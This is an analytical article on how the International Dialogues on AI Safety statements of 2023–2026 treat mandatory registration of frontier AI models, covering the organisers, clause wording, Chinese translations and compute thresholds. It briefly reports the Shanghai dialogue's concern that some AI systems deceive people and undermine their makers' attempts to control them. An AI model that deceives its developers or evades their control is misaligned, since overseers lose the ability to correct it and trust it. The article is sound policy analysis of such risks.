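# Registration of frontier AI models in the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

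## The dialogues, their five statements and the basic terms

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which scientists from China and Western countries discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement. Five took place between October 2023 and April 2026. In the 2023 and 2024 statements, the signatories asked governments to register the most capable AI models. Developers would have to enter these models in a government's records, together with information about them. The request drew notice because well-known researchers from the United States and China, which compete for the lead in AI, endorsed the same legal duty for developers in their own countries.

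In a New York Times article on the third meeting, reprinted as Portside's *Sunday Science*, Meaghan Tobin described the dialogues as one of the few settings where Chinese and Western scientists still deal with each other on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, cited the scientists' statements when it described a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western views of the risks. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had signed one of the statements.

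### Founders and organisers

Four people convened the first meeting, two from Western universities and two from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua, both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. All four have signed every statement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing laureate who spent a decade at Google, has signed each one from the second on.

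FAR AI, an American non-profit research group, organised the first meeting with two partners, as it reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts frank conversations across political divides. The stated purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation against worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

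Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop that first dialogue, went on to found the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum began as a project hosted legally and financially by FAR AI. FAR AI's history of the programme, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the separation to the second half of 2024, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced on 1 May 2025 that it was complete. The two organisations remain close, and FAR AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity. The forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs, which matters because its meetings recommend duties for those labs. One known backer is the Packard Foundation, an American charity, whose grant record *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

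Each later meeting also had a local partner. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was the partner in Beijing, and its involvement, more than any other partner's, makes it harder to describe the dialogues as purely private. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, called BAAI a quasi-government organisation, funded by both the central government and the city, and one of the leading developers of frontier models. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted the Venice meeting. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in 2025, and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted in 2026.

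### The five meetings

The statements take their names from the places, though the "Oxford" meeting was in fact some way outside the city.

| Statement | Date and place | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park, near Oxford | The case for global action on extreme AI risks |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Red lines: behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have |
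| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | AI safety as a global public good, and ways to enforce the red lines |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and may escape their control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

Some published accounts disagree on when and where the meetings took place. The original release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is dated 31 October and puts the meeting "earlier this month", so later listings that give 31 October as the date of the meeting are using the date of the statement. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, wrongly places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened there a day after the statement came out. For Venice,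 FAR AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6 September as the start of the meeting, a day later than the organisers' site and the New York Times.

Over the five meetings, the signatories described the dangers as increasingly near. In 2023 they wrote of an existential risk "in the coming decades". *Special Edition* (2025), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, whose head signed the Shanghai statement, notes that earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. In London, the signatories warned that, on current trends, groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. The London statement contains no request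 for registration. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English.

### How a meeting produces a statement

Participants in the dialogues hold discussions, draft a statement and then present it to people in power. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists in Beijing spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible forms of regulation, agreed on a text by the end of that day, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The Venice dialogue followed the same order over three days. Its sessions covered early-warning thresholds (capability levels showing that a model may be near a red line), government AI safety institutes, and methods of checking what developers and states claim. Policy experts and former heads of state joined for the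 latter part and received a text that the scientists had already agreed on. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the London statement over three days.

On the day the Oxford statement appeared, Heide and two co-authors published a guide for people who run such dialogues, which explains some of the thinking behind this format. They advised organisers to keep confidential who said what, to encourage participants to seek the truth together rather than negotiate, and to split them into working groups when the main group is stuck. They also gave a reason for publishing a text at the end. American and Chinese developers and officials might each hold back on safety measures because they expect the other side not to reciprocate, and a public text lets each see that experts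 on the other side share the worry. The guide is about safety dialogues in general, but this reasoning fits how IDAIS uses its statements. Because the discussions are confidential, outsiders see only the agreed words and cannot tell how hard anyone argued over the clause on registration.

### Who signs, and what a signature commits them to

Most signatories are academics. The nineteen signatories of the Oxford statement include computer science professors from Berkeley, Toronto, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a doctoral student. The organisers publish the later lists on the IDAIS home page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and these include more people from companies. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman, of the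 American developer Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai, and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun also signed in Shanghai.

Former officials form another group: Fu Ying, once a senior Chinese diplomat; Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; and Sana Khareghani, former head of the British government's Office for AI. Other signatories worked for organizations that belong to a state or depend on one. BAAI's chairman and its director signed in Beijing, and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first three statements. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that advises on AI standards, signed in Shanghai. Outside China, Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was assistant chief executive of Singapore's government agency for information technology and media.

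Diplomats call a meeting of this kind, where unofficial experts inform governments without binding them, a Track 2 dialogue. Participants may have close professional contacts with their governments, but by convention they speak in a personal capacity. A civil servant can attend as long as they do not represent a government there, though Ong's post shows that this distinction can be thin. The Oxford release listed Karine Perset, an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), without her title or employer.

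The statements consist of recommendations, most of them to governments, and signing one does not commit anyone to do anything about registration. A chief executive such as Zhang Peng could in principle commit a company to something, but only a legislature or a regulator can create a legal duty to register. The policy archive AGORA lists the Beijing text under the title IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and marks it as "enacted" on 11 March 2024. "Enacted" is a filing category here, and no legislature voted on the text.

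A signature can be informative even when it isn't binding. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than their American counterparts, and thought this might limit what they could say. If so, the fact that the heads of a state-funded laboratory signed a call for mandatory registration suggests that they did not expect trouble for it at home, though it does not show that anyone in government agreed.

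IDAIS is usually compared to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among others, and presents IDAIS as a similar effort. He co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he makes the comparison as a supporter of the project. It holds at least for the participants' unequal closeness to government, since Soviet participants at Pugwash were also closer to their state than the Americans were to theirs.

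### Models, training and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that qualify change as the field advances, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today. A law aimed at frontier models therefore has to change its criteria as models improve, or it will cover more and more of them.

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. During the run, computers adjust the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds, until it does well on the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. A developer can estimate this number before the run begins, whereas the model's capabilities become clear only when there is something to test. A government could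 therefore in principle ask for registration before the model exists.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can copy and alter the model. The London signatories called such releases irreversible. They complicate registration because the people who run modified copies may be harder to find than the original developer. The Oxford signatories recognized this problem and included open-source copies and derivatives in their request.

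### Registration, licensing and evaluation

Commentators easily confuse three duties that a government can impose on a developer. In a hypothetical example, a company called Larkfield is about to train a large new model.

Under a duty of registration, Larkfield sends the responsible authority a form before it starts a training run. The form might give the company's name, the planned training compute and the data centre for the run. The authority keeps the form on record. Larkfield can start the run the same afternoon without waiting for an answer. It breaks the law only if it fails to submit the form or submits false information.

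If the law requires a licence, the same form becomes an application. Larkfield can't start training until the authority has decided, and the authority can refuse, or agree on condition that the company first improves its security. Training without permission is an offence, even if the paperwork is complete. The law can also require a licence later, for releasing or operating the model.

Evaluation means testing what the model itself can do. Once Larkfield has trained a model, or partly trained one, testers check, for example, whether it can break into a computer network unaided or give useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The law may let Larkfield choose the testers and keep the results private, in which case the company can fully meet its duty without any official knowing that the model exists. Or the law may link evaluation to registration or licensing, by requiring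 the test results to go into the register or making a licence depend on them.

The Oxford statement calls for registration, independent audits of model safety, and a requirement close to a licence. Before deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines. CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is even closer to a licence because it adds that the developer does this to obtain the regulator's approval. In Venice the scientists suggested that states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, before further training or deployment. They meant this for models above the early-warning thresholds, whereas model registration was part of the minimum that every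 state should adopt.

Several of the same people have explicitly asked for licensing. Hinton, Yao, Russell and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed in Oxford and Beijing, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in the journal Science that the University of Oxford (2024) announced in May 2024. They argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. In London in 2026, the signatories asked for tests before deployment and for delayed release where a model's cyber capabilities pass a threshold, both backed by a legal compact. Larkfield could comply with all of that without ever appearing in a register.

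## What each statement says about registration

The signatories asked for registration in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, each time in a sentence or two. They did not ask for it in London, and published summaries of the Shanghai statement do not mention it. The wording of the request changed considerably in the eleven months between Oxford and Venice.

### The clauses of 2023 and 2024

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued for registration three months before the first dialogue, at Ditchley Park. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who studies how to regulate AI, later signed the first four IDAIS statements, and Cuéllar signed the one from Venice. Hadfield may well have brought the idea to Ditchley Park, but the talks were confidential, so it isn't publicly known who proposed the clause. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than twenty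 experts attended the meeting, held on 18–20 October 2023, and that some of them signed the statement. Its nineteen signatures therefore don't show that everyone present wanted mandatory registration.

In the English text, which CHAI published, the signatories ask for "mandatory registration" whenever anyone creates, sells or uses a model above some capability threshold, including "open-source copies and derivatives". They want registration to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks".

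The Oxford clause applies the duty to three activities and does not specify a type of company, so its scope is very wide. A popular model can have hundreds of millions of users, and the signatories almost certainly did not want all of them to register. They more likely meant organisations that run a model themselves or build products on it, but the clause does not make that distinction. In the same paragraph, they ask governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require developers to hand over risk assessments. Registration was thus one of several proposed ways for governments to gather information about AI.

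In Beijing, five months later, the signatories wrote: "We should immediately implement domestic registration for AI models and training runs". The thresholds could now be based on compute or capability, and a compute threshold makes it practical to register the training run as well as the finished model. The Beijing statement omits the earlier request to monitor data centres, but registering training runs would serve part of the same purpose, since very large runs take place in very large data centres.

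In the text archived as IDAIS's statement on red lines, the Beijing signatories also expanded the purpose of registration beyond visibility to include giving governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Oxford signatories wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous systems too, but they put that in a separate paragraph on red lines and shutdown.

The Beijing statement omits the word "mandatory", the reference to sale and use, and the mention of open-source copies, all of which are in the Oxford clause. The omission of "mandatory" probably matters least, because registration would have to be mandatory to work. A developer with a dangerous model could stay out of a voluntary register, and the government would then have no power over it. The word "domestic" in the Beijing statement has a precedent in the Oxford clause, which opens with "In domestic regulation".

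It is harder to tell why the Beijing statement dropped the Oxford statement's mention of open-source copies. The Beijing signatories included the head of Zhipu AI, which publishes the weights of many of its models and would find a registration duty covering every copy awkward. But HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of BAAI, which also publishes models, had signed the Oxford statement with the open-source wording in it. The wording may equally have been cut to shorten the sentence.

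By the Venice meeting in September 2024, registration had become a commitment for states to make to one another. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mentions it twice. First, national safety authorities would "commit to implement model registration and disclosures", along with incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs, agreed on in advance, that trigger a response). Later, an international body would ensure that states adopt a minimal set of measures, including registration.

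The Venice signatories gave no threshold for registration, although they did for the safety case, which developers would have to provide only for models above specified levels of capability. They probably left the registration threshold to the states that would negotiate the agreement, because a literal reading would require registering every model, including the thousands of small ones that students and hobbyists publish. The statement no longer lists training runs among the things developers register, but near the end it mentions "declarations of significant training runs", which states would make and other states might one day be able to verify.

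The statements also differ in how strongly they call for registration. The Oxford signatories "recommend" it, and those in Beijing wanted it "immediately". The Venice signatories wrote that the international community "should consider setting up" the process that includes registration. This is the mildest wording of the three, but the plan is the most ambitious because it requires a new institution and agreement between governments.

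| | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object registered | Models, including open-source copies and derivatives | Models and training runs | Models |
| Trigger | A capability threshold | Compute or capability thresholds | None given |
| Who must register | Not stated; the wording reaches anyone who creates, sells or uses such a model | Not stated; presumably the developer | Not stated; states undertake to run the system |
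| When | Not stated; creation, sale or use gives rise to the duty | Not stated; the mention of training runs points to a time before or during training | Not stated |
| Stated purpose | Visibility into emerging risks | Visibility into the most advanced AI within a country, and levers against dangerous models | Preparedness for catastrophic risks |
| International element | None in the clause; a general call for international coordination elsewhere | Globally aligned national requirements, with access to markets as the incentive | An international body that ensures states adopt registration |

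### The same model under each clause

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, trains a model far above any likely threshold and publishes the weights. Penrow, an invented software firm, downloads the model and retrains it slightly for medical work. A hospital then runs Penrow's version on its own computers.

Under the Oxford clause, Larkfield registers because it created the model, Penrow because it made a derivative, and the hospital, on a literal reading, because it uses one. The authority would have a record of where the model has gone, but the register would contain a great many entries, and a hospital might not know it had to register.

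Under the Beijing clause, Larkfield registers both the training run and the model. Penrow's retraining takes so little computation that it would fall below any sensible compute threshold, but its finished model might still exceed a capability threshold. The clause joins the two thresholds with "or", so whether Penrow must register depends on which one the government applies. The hospital probably has no duty to register. The authority would know a lot about Larkfield and perhaps nothing about Penrow or the hospital.

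The clauses also differ if Larkfield is a foreign company that only sells access to the model. The Oxford wording covers the sale. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to see the most advanced AI "in their borders", which could mean models used in the country or only those trained there.

The Venice statement does not settle whether Penrow would have to register. Each state would write its own rule within any requirements set by the international body, so Penrow might have to register in one country but not in another.

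### The Chinese versions

Tsinghua AIR's copy of the Oxford statement labels the English text as the original. The registration duty in the Chinese text applies to *rengong zhineng xitong* (人工智能系统), "AI systems", where the English has "models". A model is the trained network, while a system is usually a product built around one, with an interface, safety filters and sometimes other software. One model can be used in hundreds of products, so a register of systems could have far more entries than a register of models.

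This difference is poor evidence of a deliberate choice between "model" and "system", however, because the Chinese translation is loose. Later in the same Chinese sentence the duty covers "model use" (模型使用), so the translator seems to have treated the two terms as interchangeable. The Chinese clause also begins "in government regulation", without the word "domestic", and mentions "certain capability thresholds" where the English has a single threshold. Elsewhere in the English text, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese has *jiang* (将), "will". The Chinese does keep the word "mandatory", as *qiangzhi* (强制).

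Tsinghua AIR reprinted the official Chinese translation of the Venice statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The Chinese term *moxing zhuce* (模型注册) means "model registration", so the object of registration is a model, as it is in the English. The translators added *zhidu* (制度), a system of rules, so that states commit to "systems of model registration and disclosure". This makes it a little clearer than in the English that each state would have to set up a standing arrangement. They translated the "minimal set of effective" measures as a "basic" set, leaving out "effective". For the declarations of training runs they used *shenbao* (申报), which Chinese speakers also use for customs and tax declarations.

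In the English summary of the research programme, states would verify claims by developers "and potentially other states". The Chinese summary omits "potentially", though the detailed passage further down keeps the cautious wording.

Both Chinese texts use *zhuce* for registration, but Chinese regulators call the procedures they already apply to generative AI services *bei'an* (备案, filing) and *dengji* (登记, also usually translated as registration). A Chinese official would therefore not necessarily read the statements as a request to extend the existing system, although an English reader who sees "registration" in both the statements and translations of *dengji* could easily do so.

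### What the clauses leave open

None of the statements gives a numerical threshold for registration. The Beijing statement calls for registration above "certain" thresholds, which a government could set high enough to cover only two companies or low enough to cover two hundred and still follow the wording.

The statements also leave open what a registry entry would contain. In Oxford the signatories wanted developers to share risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions about how their systems would behave, but they made this a separate request, addressed to "relevant authorities". The Venice phrase "registration and disclosures" also lists the two separately. An entry could therefore contain only a name and a date, or it could include all of those documents.

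The signatories did not name an agency to keep the register either. In Venice they urged states to "develop authorities" that can detect and respond to AI incidents, which suggests that many countries had no agency that could keep one. They also set no penalty for a developer who fails to register or submits false information. The Beijing statement includes a sanction, exclusion from global markets, but it depends on whether a country's regulations meet the global standards, so a single developer's failure to register would not trigger it.

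None of the three clauses mentions public access. Every purpose in the table concerns what governments know or can do, so a register kept secret from the public would satisfy all three.

Such gaps are normal in a text of a page or two that scientists agree on within days, but they make the proposal's influence hard to trace. Because the request has so few details, a law can easily resemble it, and the resemblance is weak evidence that the legislature took anything from it.

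### What followed in Shanghai and London

The organisers' summary of the Shanghai dialogue, on the IDAIS home page, lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design. The first covers safety evaluations, attempts by testers to make a model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. Concordia AI lists the same three and adds that much of the content echoes earlier IDAIS statements. DataYuan's *WAIC 2025* also mentions third-party assessments and "mandatory risk disclosures", but it is a less reliable account, by a Chinese trade outlet that covered the conference held just after the dialogue.

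None of these accounts mentions a register, but that is only weak evidence that the Shanghai statement doesn't. The organisers' summaries of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements also leave out registration, though all three statements include it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the release about Beijing, covers it only with the phrase "a series of measures" for enforcing the red lines. The summaries do show that registration was not among the main requests in Shanghai, but the statement could still mention it further down.

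The full text of the London statement, on the Tsinghua AIR website, has no registration clause. The signatories asked the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test frontier systems for cyberattack capabilities and for help with biological weapons. Governments and developers would jointly set the cyber thresholds for tests and delayed release, and a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" would establish these duties. The signatories did not say whether this compact would be a treaty, a contract between a government and a company, or ordinary legislation, and the Chinese term, *falü qiyue* (法律契约), is just as unclear.

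The Oxford signatories wanted the government to have a record of the use of powerful models. The London signatories wanted developers to control access to the models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities, for example by verifying users' identities. This might do part of what registration would have done, by producing a record of who uses such a model, but the company would hold that record.

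The change is larger for open-weight models. The Oxford clause would still have applied to copies of a model after its release. The London signatories concentrated on measures before release. They said developers should filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, and should hold back a model with dangerous cyber capabilities while others repair the weaknesses it could exploit. If Larkfield has already published its weights, little in the London text would help a government learn about Penrow or the hospital.

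A government would also learn about some models without a register. The signatories wanted the relevant authorities to have early access to systems that might give substantial help with biological weapons, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". But this applies only to systems that somebody already suspects of being dangerous. The London text doesn't explain how an authority would hear of them in time, and it contains no duty to report a training run. Testing these systems seems to require some form of advance notice, which is roughly what the Beijing clause would have supplied.

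### Possible reasons for the change

The London statement does not explain why registration is absent, and neither do the accounts of the meeting by Tsinghua AIR and Tsinghua IIIS. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the texts and from events at the time.

One possibility is that legislation had made the request unnecessary. Ya-Qin Zhang made a similar claim at the time of the Venice meeting. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang as calling the IDAIS statements a source of reference for many governments' policies and regulations, "including China". Zhang did not mention registration or name a regulation, and as a founder of the dialogues had an interest in their success.

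China keeps a large register of generative AI services. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services completed national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025, and local regulators registered another 435 applications or functions. But the duty applies only to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A developer could carry out an enormous training run for internal use without offering such a service, and the Beijing signatories wanted governments to see runs like that. If the signatories had thought the matter settled, they would probably also have said so. In Venice they praised governments for setting up AI safety institutes before asking for more, but the London text doesn't acknowledge registers in this way.

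Political resistance is another possible explanation, though the signatories' later requests weaken it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order that had required developers to report very large training runs, and the signatories may have judged that a new request for registration had no chance in Washington. But they went on to ask for delayed releases, which companies would like even less because a delay can cost a developer far more than filing a form. They also asked for a legal compact, which is no easier to get through a hostile government than a register.

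A narrower version of this explanation fits better. In London the signatories appealed to the United States and China in particular to recognise a "common threat" from criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The two governments can cooperate against these without revealing much about their own companies. Registration as the Venice signatories conceived it leads towards declarations of training runs, which would tell a rival what a country's leading laboratories are doing. The London signatories wanted both governments to act within a year, so they had good reason to leave registration out, though nobody involved has given this as the motive.

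The change of theme explains more. The Shanghai meeting was about systems that deceive their makers and the London meeting was about AI-assisted attacks. Both themes make it urgent to know what a particular model can do, which a test can show better than a register that lists models. The London signatories had space to mention registration, since they included air filtration and memory-safe programming languages. The wider debate about treaties changed in a similar way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a compute threshold above which development requires "rigorous oversight", including audits of models and of information security.

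The founders had cared more about proof of safety than about registration. In the 2023 press release, Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training and deployment, and Russell added that otherwise "they cannot build or deploy their systems". Neither mentioned registration. Its best-known supporters never promoted the registration clause, so it would not be surprising if they dropped it once they had a more specific danger to write about.

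The earlier signatories asked for both registration and testing in Oxford and again in Venice, so they did not see the two as alternatives. Hadfield also signed in Shanghai, so a change of supporters does not obviously explain why registration is missing from that statement. In London the signatories described their measures against cyberattacks as "illustrative steps" and as "necessary but not sufficient", so they may still have wanted registers without listing them.

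## Which models would have to be registered

The Beijing clause covers models above either a compute or a capability threshold, so it includes a small model with dangerous capabilities as well as a very large one that may be harmless. The signatories gave no numbers, so the figures in public debate come from two sets of rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the revoked American executive order of 2023.

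### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, D:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

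Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield would have to register the model if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, but not if it were 10^26.

Larkfield's model is about the size of a real one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) used the simple formula to estimate the Meta model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

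An authority can check the estimate against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves and the length of the run. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically achieve 20% to 60% of the top speed. At 40%, Larkfield would need a cluster of that size for about nine weeks. The results of the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so a model near the threshold may be above it by one method and below it by the other. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

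N is the number of parameters active for each token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. If Larkfield trained such a model with 50 billion active parameters on the same data, the compute would be 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds, however large the whole model was.

A government also has to decide which computation counts. Erben and colleagues would count only what went into the final model, not abandoned experiments. The decision is harder when a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. The total is 10^26, but by default they would count only the largest component, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

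### Why a fixed line ages

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a model as capable as Larkfield's, and later halve it again. A competitor could then match Larkfield with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP after the first improvement and 0.9 × 10^25 after the second. The second figure is below both compute thresholds, so the competitor would not have to register under either, even though its model is as capable as Larkfield's.

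The leading developers have mostly put such savings into bigger models. Between 2018 and 2024 the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to Erben and colleagues, so more and more models pass any fixed threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to mid-2025. The first model it placed above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its slow scenario gave about 10 models and its fast scenario about 80.

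*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) contains a separate forecast, which also covers a line that moves with the largest training run.

| Line | Public models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 (45–148) |
| One tenth of the largest run so far | Not given | 14–16 (6–35) |

The choice between the two fixed thresholds would have mattered to companies whose staff signed in Beijing. Epoch AI's list includes two models from Zhipu AI and one from ByteDance, all between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Judging by that list, both companies would have had to register models under the lower threshold, but neither would have under the higher one.

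These counts are partly guesswork because many developers do not publish the figures. Epoch AI rates its estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33 models. It also lists 22 other models that it estimates are below 10^25 but could be above it.

### Triggers based on capability

To base a registration requirement on capability, a government has to choose an ability, a test for it and a threshold score. One of the five red lines in the Beijing statement concerns cyberattacks that a system carries out by itself. To test for this ability, an authority might prepare a hundred practice networks and require registration of any model that breaks into at least forty of them without human help. It would also have to specify how hard testers must try to get the model to succeed, since a model often does better with good tools and repeated attempts.

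The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, published an early design of this kind in its *Governance Framework Figure* (2023), a table that uses a scale of danger based on one from Anthropic. Developers have no duties at the lowest level, which includes programs that only play chess. At the second level, they have to register with the national authority. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon, but the instructions are unreliable or no better than what a search engine would find. The table also has a column for hardware triggers, but the entry for this level is "none", so registration depends only on a model's capability.

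The signatories in Beijing knew that suitable tests were lacking. According to the IDAIS text, they wanted researchers to develop methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also asked for investment in automated evaluation so that testing could keep pace with the models.

### What a developer knows before training

The Future of Life Institute listed registration among its requirements for training, when there may not yet be a model to test. Developers can use smaller experiments to forecast how well a large model will predict the next word. But breaking into a network is an individual task, and according to Erben and colleagues, compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks.

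Compute is much easier to know in advance. In Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer has a rough idea of the model's size three to twelve months before training. It has a reliable estimate once it commits the machines, between a few days and two weeks before the start. Training usually takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice to the regulator before training, a fuller one when training is complete, and another when the model is final. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for the strictest rules, so the duty can arise before training is over.

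A government that wants to register training runs before they start therefore has to use a compute threshold. A capability threshold is better suited to finished models, or to partly trained ones that the developer tests at intervals. If capability were the only trigger, the authority might first hear of Larkfield's model months after the run began, when staff could already be using it and thieves could already have copied the weights.

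A capability threshold also gives developers a reason not to test, because a company that never measures its model's hacking skills will not find out that it has to register. In Venice the signatories wanted states to make regular testing mandatory. But an authority would not want to test every student's model, so it needs an easier way to decide whose models to test, and compute is the obvious one.

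### The early-warning thresholds of the Venice statement

The Venice signatories used capability thresholds to decide how much evidence of safety a developer must provide. A model below the early-warning thresholds would need "only limited testing and evaluation". For models above them, the signatories wanted the safety case to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. They presented this as a way to harmonise the voluntary policies in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

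A model can be above the registration threshold and below every early-warning threshold. Larkfield might register its training run, test the finished model, find that it is poor at hacking and biology, and have little more to do. If the company later trains the model further and improves its hacking skills, the model may pass an early-warning threshold, and Larkfield would then owe a safety case even though the model is already registered.

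The Venice text does not specify how the two kinds of threshold should relate, but the registration threshold would have to be lower. The authority needs to know that a model exists before it can ask whether the model is near a red line. If both thresholds were at the same level, the government would learn of each model only when the model already needed a safety case.

### Does compute still track capability?

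The case for a compute threshold depends on more compute producing more capable models, which it generally does across many tasks and a wide range of model sizes. Epoch AI tested this relationship by estimating models' compute from their benchmark scores and comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small when comparing models whose compute differs by a factor of a thousand, but large for models near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

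Epoch AI did not apply this method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because the relationship may be different for them. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. In use, the models also work through many intermediate steps before answering, which takes extra computation (inference-time compute). The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains increasingly come from such techniques, though larger initial training runs still help.

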